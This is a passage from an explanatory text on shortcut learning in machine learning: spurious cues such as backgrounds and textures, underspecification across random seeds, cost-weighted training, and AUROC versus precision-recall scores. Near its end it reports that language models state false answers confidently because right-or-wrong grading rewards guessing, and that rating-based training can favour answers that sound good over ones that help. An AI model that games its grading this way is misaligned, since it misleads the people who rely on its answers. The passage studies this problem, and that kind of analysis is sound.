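Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images,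 and the other group sizes below are estimates based on the 95% split.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 73% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 0% |

A rule that classifies birds by background alone is 95% accurate on data like the training set, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. When performance is measured by average accuracy, a one-point gain on all the other images outweighs a loss of up to 84 points on waterbirds on land.

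The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in three ways. The test images showed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, to measure the rare groups more precisely. For the average below, the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data, so the average is what an ordinary held-out test would show.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images |
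|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

After one pass, the network behaved much like the background rule. The strong penalty prevented it from fitting every training image, and it misclassified most of the smallest group, as expected from the formula. The first row needs another explanation, because that network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet still got 40% of the worst group's test images wrong.

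Waterbirds are also the rarer kind of bird, so a network that favoured the more common answer would do badly on the same 56 images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives a reason to discount this explanation. Networks with no earlier training on other pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%, compared with 31.6% when they were trained on both kinds of bird equally often. The link between bird and background therefore seems to matter much more than the shortage of waterbirds.

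### Why a learner uses a cue it does not need

A network with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training data in many ways. It can learn what waterbirds look like, or it can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires them to memorise fewer examples. Waterbirds has only about 240 exceptions, so a network that uses the background has little to memorise.

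Researchers tested the effect of model size after weighting the training examples so that each group counted equally. On Waterbirds, a small model that could not fit all the training images had a worst-group error (the error rate on the group it classified least accurately) of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit all the images had a worst-group error of 42.4% at best. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. There, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the largest. Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the large ones.

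The researchers then reproduced the pattern with 3,000 artificial examples that they could fully control. Each example had 100 numbers that reflected the true label and 100 that reflected a cue. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and its numbers were much less noisy than the label's. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and large models had about 55%, which is worse than guessing. Large models did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or made it agree with the label only half the time, so size did harm only when the cue usually matched the label and its numbers were less noisy than the label's.

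In those artificial data, the cue carried information that the noisy features lacked. But a bird's shape should be enough to identify it, so a learner should not need the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies tasks designed to be as easy as possible, in which the reliable feature always gives the right answer, the cue takes only two values, and within each class the cue is independent of everything else about the picture.

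In the simplest such task, the label y is +1 or −1 and the reliable feature equals y. The cue equals yB in a share p of the examples and −yB in the rest, where B is its strength. A linear classifier gives the reliable feature a weight w and the cue a weight v, adds up the two products, and answers with the sign of the total. One standard method, the max-margin classifier, looks for the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Here that means minimising $w^2 + v^2$ subject to

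$$w + Bv \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w - Bv \ge 1$$

The first condition comes from the examples in which the cue is right, and the second from those in which it is wrong. The solution is w = 1 and v = 0. The classifier ignores the cue, even if the cue is right 99% of the time, because any weight on it requires a larger w to compensate in the exceptions.

Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued cue to images of handwritten digits, as a stand-in for background colour, and trained a max-margin classifier to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then reversed the cue in the test. The more closely the cue had matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did, although the digits alone were enough to separate the two classes. The researchers attribute this to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, in the data.

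**Geometric skew** concerns the size of the weights. In the simple task, one weight on one reliable feature is enough for every example. Handwritten digits vary, so a classifier needs larger weights to get thousands of them right by a given margin than to do so for a few dozen. If it puts some weight v on the cue, the cue supplies Bv of the required margin for each majority example, and the pixels have to supply only 1 − Bv. For each exception, the pixels have to supply 1 + Bv. The classifier then needs less weight on the pixels to fit the thousands of majority examples, and only a little more to fit the exceptions, because there are so few of them. The solution with the smallest weights overall therefore includes some weight on the cue, and longer training does not remove it.

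**Statistical skew** concerns time. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a system in use has taken only a limited number of them. With one common loss, the average loss in the simple task is

$$p\,e^{-(w+Bv)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w-Bv)}$$

Starting from zero, training raises both weights. The cue's contribution Bv grows until the two terms are equal, at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 1.47 when p is 0.95. The reliable weight w has no upper limit, but it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. With that p and B = 2, Bv at first grows 3.6 times as fast as w, and the classifier gets every exception wrong until w overtakes Bv. This fits the behavior of the Waterbirds network after a single pass through the data, though a deep network is far more complicated than two weights.

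Both skews disappear when the cue agrees with the label exactly half the time. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that, in tasks this easy, linear classifiers rely on the cue only if one of the skews is present. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but the researchers found the effects of both skews in networks trained on digits and small colour photographs.

### Texture and shape

Some cues are part of the object itself. An elephant's outline or its skin is usually enough to identify it in a photograph. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each picture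 for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks chose it less often, from 17.2% of the time for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All four recognised the photographs of objects and textures used to make the pictures. But the object photographs also showed the objects' own textures, and the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. They may therefore have chosen texture partly because they were poor at recognising shape alone, although silhouettes and drawings also look unlike the networks' training photographs.

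To find out whether the data or the type of network was responsible, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outlines but made the textures useless. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Since the type of network had not changed, it must have been capable of using shape all along, but ordinary photographs had not required it to.

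Another test showed that the original task requires little information about shape. A modified network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, included the right label in its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted pictures, the figure was 10.0%. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what objects look like as a whole.

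Relying on texture can help a network recognize ordinary photographs. The network trained only on repainted pictures identified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly on its first guess, against 76.1% for the standard one. But the network trained on repainted pictures did better on almost every kind of distorted image, though not on blurred ones. Designers who want a system to work in fog or with a poor camera may want it to depend more on shape, and they cannot check whether it does with a held-out test on clear photographs.

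### The sex ratio in chest X-ray training sets

Experiments can also remove people from the training data. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH X-rays, 56.5% of which show men. They varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant, so a difference in results could not come from women having had, say, fewer cases of pneumonia in the data. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections of images.

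Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. The same pattern held for three types of network and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, rather than none, the average AUC for that sex across all the diseases was significantly lower than with equal numbers.

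The researchers found no significant difference in performance for women between a network trained on equal numbers of women and men and one trained only on women, and the same held for men. A developer with room for a fixed number of images would therefore gain little by training on only one sex. Replacing three quarters of the women's images with men's, however, measurably reduced performance for women.

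The experiment does not show whether the number of women's images or their proportion matters, because the total was fixed and both fell together. Adding men's images while keeping the number of women's images constant would separate the two effects. If only the number matters, a hospital with few images of women could safely add any number of men's images. The researchers also did not test what the networks had failed to learn about the missing sex. They suggest that differences in anatomy change the images, which is plausible for chest X-rays but may not apply to retinal scans.

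### Networks that differ only by chance

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. Most developers choose it arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet photographs with the same procedure, changing only the seed. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and varied only the random choices in its final stage of training. They then tested all the networks on ordinary held-out photographs, on photographs they had degraded, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

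| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A developer could not have used the held-out test to pick the networks that would do better on degraded images, because the small differences in held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which ones would. The researchers call a training procedure like this underspecified, because the data and the performance measure do not fully determine how the system will behave, which then depends on the random seed.

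Underspecification explains the differences between the networks, but not the low scores they share. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. Choosing the best of the 50 seeds would have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

Changing only the random seed used in training can change how a medical system behaves. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, each trained with a different seed and tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on these images than on the standard test, by more than the smaller number of images could easily explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that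 classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. Only accuracy on type IV skin, on the Fitzpatrick scale, varied by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). This is weaker evidence, because with four skin types tested there is about an 11% chance that at least one would give a result that low, and the researchers call it exploratory. The seed also affected how far language systems relied on links between gender and occupation, and whether a system that predicts kidney injury relied on the patient's physiology or on the hospital's routines.

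D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model needs a spurious cue to get the best possible score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the photograph, so the classifier could not get the best score on such data without using the ink. Training with more random seeds does not help in this case, since every well-trained network will learn to use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training set.

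Waterbirds belongs to neither type. A network that recognised every bird would score higher than one that relied on the background, so the background is not needed for the best score. The rule the network learns is not a matter of chance either, because both skews make it more likely to use the background.

### Cues left by the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can't see, which cameras and software leave in the pixels, for example when a program compresses a picture into a JPEG file. Photographs of the same subject often come from similar sources, so these traces can be linked to what the picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

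The researchers measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value for JPEG settings and labels was only 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

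The researchers then controlled the link between picture category and JPEG settings. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 combinations of settings and recompressed the pictures, using the assigned combination for a chosen share of them and a random one for the rest. As that share rose, networks trained on the pictures became better at identifying the settings and more likely to confuse two pictures because their settings matched. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same artificial link and fell on the original test pictures, although weak links caused no noticeable fall. The networks also became better at identifying resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to anything, so the networks had apparently learned to notice fine pixel patterns in general.

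A similar experiment used associations that already existed in LAION. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million photographs with weak, typical and strong associations between topic and camera settings (V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). The camera consistently interfered most with the networks trained on the strongest set. Nobody would find these cues by looking through the pictures, however carefully they checked.

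### Learning the same data differently

The training data do not fully determine whether a network will use a cue. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. Once it gets most Waterbirds images right from the background, and with confidence, its loss on them is close to zero and little remains to push it towards the bird. Li and colleagues instead trained generative classifiers, which learn the probability of the picture given the label and then apply Bayes' rule:

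$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The image classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, it adds noise, tries to remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the best reconstruction. In a photo of a bird, the model has to reconstruct the bird as well as the background, so it cannot reduce its loss very far with the background alone.

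On Waterbirds, with all models trained from scratch, the generative classifier had an average accuracy of 96.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 88.8% and 32.2% for an ordinary network. When trained on tissue images from three hospitals, it reached 90.8% accuracy on images from a fourth, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary network. On a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. On CelebA, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy of 69.4% was hardly better than the 68.9% of an ordinary network trained on both hair colours equally often. The image comparisons changed both the type of network and the way it learned, so these figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

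A network might also stop relying on a shortcut if training lasts long enough. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) put coloured borders around the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each class had its own colour, which appeared with a chosen probability. They then tested the trained networks on pictures without borders.

| Probability of the matching border colour in training | Accuracy without borders |
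|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

With a perfect link, the networks learned nothing useful about the objects and scored about the 10% expected from guessing. When one picture in twenty broke the link, accuracy rose to 58.5%. This agrees with Janizek's point about perfect links in the COVID-19 scans.

The paper's explanation of when a network abandons a shortcut is much less well supported. According to this explanation, shortcut solutions have larger weights, so a penalty on large weights slowly moves the network towards better solutions, and a stronger penalty does so sooner. The predicted relation between the penalty and the delay did not hold in the border experiment. Networks with a moderate penalty also did no better without borders (55% to 58%) than networks with a weak one (58% to 69%). On Waterbirds, the networks did not make the predicted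 switch. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of solution has the larger weights. The border results are informative without the theory, but they give a developer no reason to expect longer training to remove a shortcut.

### Planted cues and real ones

Most of these experiments use cues that the researchers planted. This lets them change only the cue, but it also makes the task cleaner than any a developer is likely to face. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the groups in their artificial data differ only in the label and the cue, whereas real groups can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. Researchers who plant a cue also know what to test for, but the developers of a pneumonia detector have to find the cue first.

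Cues that nobody added to the data can have effects just as large. In CelebA, where the photographs already linked hair colour with sex, a standard network had an average accuracy of 94.8% but an accuracy of only 41.1% on the worst group, blond men. The link with sex may not explain the whole gap, because blond men may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as shorter hair or more frequent disagreement about its colour.

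Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, tested pairs of sounds that occur together in ordinary recordings. They trained five classifiers, one for each pair. Every training clip of the target sound also contained a companion sound, such as laughter with applause or wind with birdsong, and they kept the companion sound out of every other class. They then tested each classifier on clips of the target sound with and without its companion. Their score is the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

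| Target sound | Companion in training | Score with companion | Score without companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The other clips were the same in both tests, so the whole fall comes from the target sounds. The share of target sounds recognised fell by twice the difference shown, which for liquids is more than 50 percentage points. The dog classifier showed no sign of relying on the clock, even though every dog clip in its training data contained one and no other clip did. The researchers do not establish why, but the clock may be too faint to help, or a bark too easy to recognise without it.

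These recordings are more realistic than pasted birds but give less control. Applause with laughter may come from a comedy show and applause without it from a concert, where the clapping sounds different. A classifier trained without any laughter scored 0.801 on applause with laughter and 0.899 on applause without it.

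## Experiments that change the performance measure

Researchers can also hold the data fixed and change the score. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by training models on the same patients to predict either cost or chronic illness. Designers' other choices about the score include how much each kind of error counts, how to combine a system's errors into one number, and which cases to average over.

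### The threshold that follows from the costs of errors

Suppose a network gives a patient a probability p of having pneumonia. A false positive costs a and a false negative costs b, in whatever units the designers choose. Flagging the patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of pb. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

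$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then a is 1, b is 99 and the threshold is 1%. It is then better to flag a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia, even though the patient is very probably healthy, because flagging has an expected loss of 0.97 and not flagging has one of 2.97. Police chiefs who judge a face recognition threshold by the number of leads it produces are in effect setting a to zero, as if false alarms did no harm.

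The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among patients the network gives a 3% chance of pneumonia, about 3% have it. If only 0.5% have it, the rule will flag patients who should not be flagged.

Designers can instead put the costs into training, by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. A network that minimises this weighted loss should report an inflated probability,

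$$p_w = \frac{99\,p}{99\,p + (1-p)}$$

When p is 1%, this comes to exactly 50%, so flagging patients above 50% on the inflated scale is the same as flagging those above 1% on the ordinary one. In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions if the network learns equally well either way. Many developers prefer to weight the loss because they expect the network to learn more about the cases that matter most to them.

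### Training with the designers' own weights

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation on the NIH chest X-rays and found the opposite. The researchers kept the 91,324 scans that had a single label, either a disease or "no finding", and trained a 121-layer network to choose between the labels. In one version, pneumonia scans counted 99 times as much as other scans during training. In the other, all scans counted equally, and the researchers then applied the 99-to-1 weights by converting the trained network's probabilities with a multi-class version of the formula above. They trained each version five times.

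They then scored both versions on held-out scans by the weighted loss, which weighted training is supposed to reduce. The average was 0.805 for the networks trained with the weights and 0.749 for those trained without them, about 7% lower. The worst of the five networks trained without weights had a lower loss (0.755) than the best of the five trained with them (0.796).

The researchers repeated the experiment with three other conditions visible on chest X-rays and with two sets of small photographs, giving the 99-to-1 weight to a different class each time. The table also shows a score for the final decisions. Each right answer earns weighted credit, so a higher score is better.

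| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Decision score, weights in training | Decision score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
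| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower average loss every time, although the results of individual runs overlapped for infiltration. The decisions changed much less, and the average decision scores for an enlarged heart and for infiltration were identical, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves across a threshold.

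Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that the loss determines both which answer the network should give based on what it has learned and how much it gains by learning more. The weights affect the answer correctly but can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose the features a network has learned so far indicate a 50% chance of pneumonia for each patient in a group, and another feature of the scan would split the group into halves with chances of 30% and 70%. Without weights, learning the feature moves the network's answer from 50% to 30% or 70%. With weights, the answer is already 99% and moves only to 97.7% or 99.6%. If the two weights add up to one in both cases, learning the feature lowers the average loss by 0.041 without the extra weight on pneumonia and by 0.0017 with it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so the extra weight makes the incentive to learn the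 feature about 25 times weaker.

The experiment does not establish this account, though it is plausible. The researchers note that the effect reverses at extreme probabilities, where the weights make learning more valuable. Only 0.3% of the training scans showed pneumonia, so many patients must have had a very low probability of having it. Weighting also makes training depend heavily on a few examples. By a rough calculation, the training data held about 190 pneumonia scans, and the weights gave them nearly a quarter of the total influence, so any peculiarity of those scans would strongly affect what the model learned.

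The researchers consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it because unweighted networks did worse than weighted ones when their probabilities were not corrected afterwards. But uncorrected probabilities would score badly on a weighted loss however much the network had learned, so that comparison does not rule out the explanation. The result for cats is better evidence that rare examples are not the only cause of the improvement, since every class in CIFAR-10 is equally common and the weighted loss still fell by 27%.

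The finding may not extend far beyond tasks like these. It comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and nearly all the tests used the same 99-to-1 ratio. In earlier work, three of the four researchers had studied networks that only classified scans as showing pneumonia or not, and the effect there was small. They suspect that it grows with the number of classes. The study suggests that designers still account for the costs of errors, but by applying them to the network's probabilities. This also lets two hospitals with different priorities share one network and set their own thresholds.

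### Two areas under a curve

Developers often compare models before anyone has decided how to weigh false positives against false negatives or where to set the threshold, so they use a score that covers every threshold. One such score is the AUC used in earlier sections, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Another is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

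Many textbooks and papers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when a condition is rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose it. They searched more than 1.5 million scientific papers for the recommendation and found that writers often give no source for it or cite papers that do not make the argument.

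Their own argument starts by writing the two areas in a similar form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen person who has the condition, and let FPR(t) be the false positive rate with the threshold at t. Then

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

$$\text{Precision-recall area} = 1 - P(\text{healthy})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The important difference is the denominator, which is the share of all people who score above t. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false positives there count for more.

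For example, a model might rank ten patients by likelihood of illness and place the two who are ill second and eighth. Swapping either ill patient with the healthy patient one place above would improve the ranking.

| Ranks of the two ill patients | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 (original) | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 8 (swap at the top) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 7 (swap lower down) | 0.625 | 0.393 |

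Both swaps correct one mistake and raise the ROC area equally, but the swap at the top raises the precision-recall area 14 times as much. Suppose the condition is common in group A and rare in group B. If the model's probabilities are roughly right, patients from group A will fill most of the top places and patients from group B most of the lower ones. A team that selects models by the precision-recall area will then prefer the model that has improved for group A. In the extreme case, McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated for group B, then as the condition becomes ever rarer in that group, the single correction that raises the precision-recall area most will almost certainly involve two people from group A.

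They also simulated model selection with two groups of 100 people, in which 5% and 1% had the condition. At each step, the simulation shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version with the best score. Selecting by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area improved it in the group with more cases and made it worse in the other. The second group had only about one case, but the pattern held on average over 20 simulated datasets.

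The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets, including Adult, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the condition was much more common in one group, models with a higher area under the precision-recall curve tended to give that group a larger advantage. Where the two groups had similar rates, the results were mixed.

The precision-recall area still suits some purposes. If a clinic can follow up only the 20 highest-ranked patients and false alarms are expensive, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. When missing a case is the worse error, as with pneumonia, the first mistakes to correct are low scores for ill patients, but the precision-recall area gives these the least weight. The ROC area gives all mistakes equal weight, which is a reasonable default when nobody knows how people will use the model.

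### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the usual practice of picking the model with the highest held-out accuracy often works, although earlier experiments had given reasons to distrust it. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each on data from the same source as its training data and on data from elsewhere. Models that did better on data from the same source nearly always did better on the other data too.

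Models' accuracy on the original test data closely predicted their accuracy on new data. With the accuracy scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the results fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a fresh collection of similar pictures, and for 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. The models lost accuracy on the new data but kept almost the same ranking. Training for longer or on more pictures from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

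This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that networks with the same held-out accuracy can differ widely on pixelated pictures. A line drawn through models of very different quality is little help in predicting which of two nearly equal models will do better elsewhere. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. They tested breast cancer detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital that used different staining and equipment. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one.

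*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that average accuracy on new data can rise while accuracy falls on a large part of that data. The paper responds to some researchers who have taken the line as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, because better models ought to do worse on new data if they relied more on misleading cues. Suppose model A is less accurate than model B on familiar pictures, and both are then tested on 1,000 new ones. On 700 of these, A gets 70% right and B gets 85%. On the other 300, A gets 60% right and B gets 45%. B is more accurate overall, by 73% to 67%, although it is much worse on nearly a third of the pictures.

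To look for such subsets, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. A program then searched for a subset of a given size S on which the models' accuracy had the most negative correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. It gave every example j a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjusted the weights step by step to minimise

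$$\text{corr}\big(\text{familiar accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the selected examples}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where λ sets how strictly the program keeps to the chosen size. The correlation runs from 1, when better models on familiar data are always better on the subset too, to −1, when they are always worse.

| New data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Subset | Correlation, subset |
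|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 30,000 | −0.90 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 |
| Wildlife photographs from another site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 |

On 70% of the chest X-rays, then, models that scored better on the usual test tended to do worse. In a collection of sketches, the largest such subset contained only 250 of 3,929 pictures. The result for hospital 5 is doubtful, because a few extreme models can dominate an ordinary correlation, and a correlation based only on the models' ranks was positive for that subset, at 0.28.

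### Are the subsets only hard or mislabelled?

A program that chooses among tens of thousands of examples may find a pattern that is only an accident of the models it was given. Salaudeen and colleagues ran checks that make this unlikely. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations in the table. For the X-rays, the negative correlation was weaker but still present when they chose the examples with some families of network and tested the subset on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation of the full set.

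To test whether the program had collected examples that are hard for every model, or those with wrong labels, the researchers made comparison subsets from the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlation on these subsets was usually close to zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The correlation was clearly negative in a few cases, such as −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, but the program's own subset of that size reached −0.98.

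Wrong labels are harder to dismiss. If a scan shows disease but is labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Mislabelled scans can therefore produce the reversal that the program looks for, and the checks on separate models would not expose them, since the label is wrong for every model. A new hospital that used different criteria for a "finding" would have the same effect. The comparison with the most misclassified examples only partly addresses this, because weaker models will often match the wrong labels, which keeps those scans out of the comparison.

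Two other results suggest that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. First, the selected X-rays differed from the rest in ways that make medical sense. More of the patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%), and the proportions with medical devices also differed. Second, the researchers tested general models that link pictures with text, which they had not trained on these datasets. The models that were more accurate on the familiar X-rays were also more accurate on the selected ones, with a correlation of 0.94. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better models should have scored worse on those X-rays. However, these models may be too inaccurate on X-rays for this to be a fair test. Asking radiologists to relabel a few hundred of the selected scans would be a more direct check.

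Even with that doubt, the study makes accuracy on the line less reassuring. Held-out accuracy is still a fair guide to average accuracy on new data, but not to whether a model has improved for every kind of patient.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often state false things with confidence. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

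The researchers blame part of this on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has an expected score above zero, so a model never does better on average by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined use this kind of grading.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each reliably answer 60. On the other 40, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and has a 10% chance of being right each time. The first model scores 60 with no errors. The second averages 64 correct answers and 36 errors, so it ranks higher on accuracy.

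Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the target t in the question. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is the cost-based threshold again, with the penalty as the cost of a wrong answer and the point for a right one as the cost of staying silent. If t is 50%, the penalty is one point, and the guesser's score falls to 64 − 36 = 28 against 60 for the cautious model.

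The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what a model would do if developers optimised it for such tests. The researchers did not train the same model under both rules to see how much its behaviour changed. They also prove that a model trained to imitate text will make some errors even if the text contains none, so grading is not the only cause. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. They use grading to explain why later training fails to remove such errors. Like the thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, right-or-wrong grading can favour an answer that sounds good over one that helps.

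### Scoring a model that cheats

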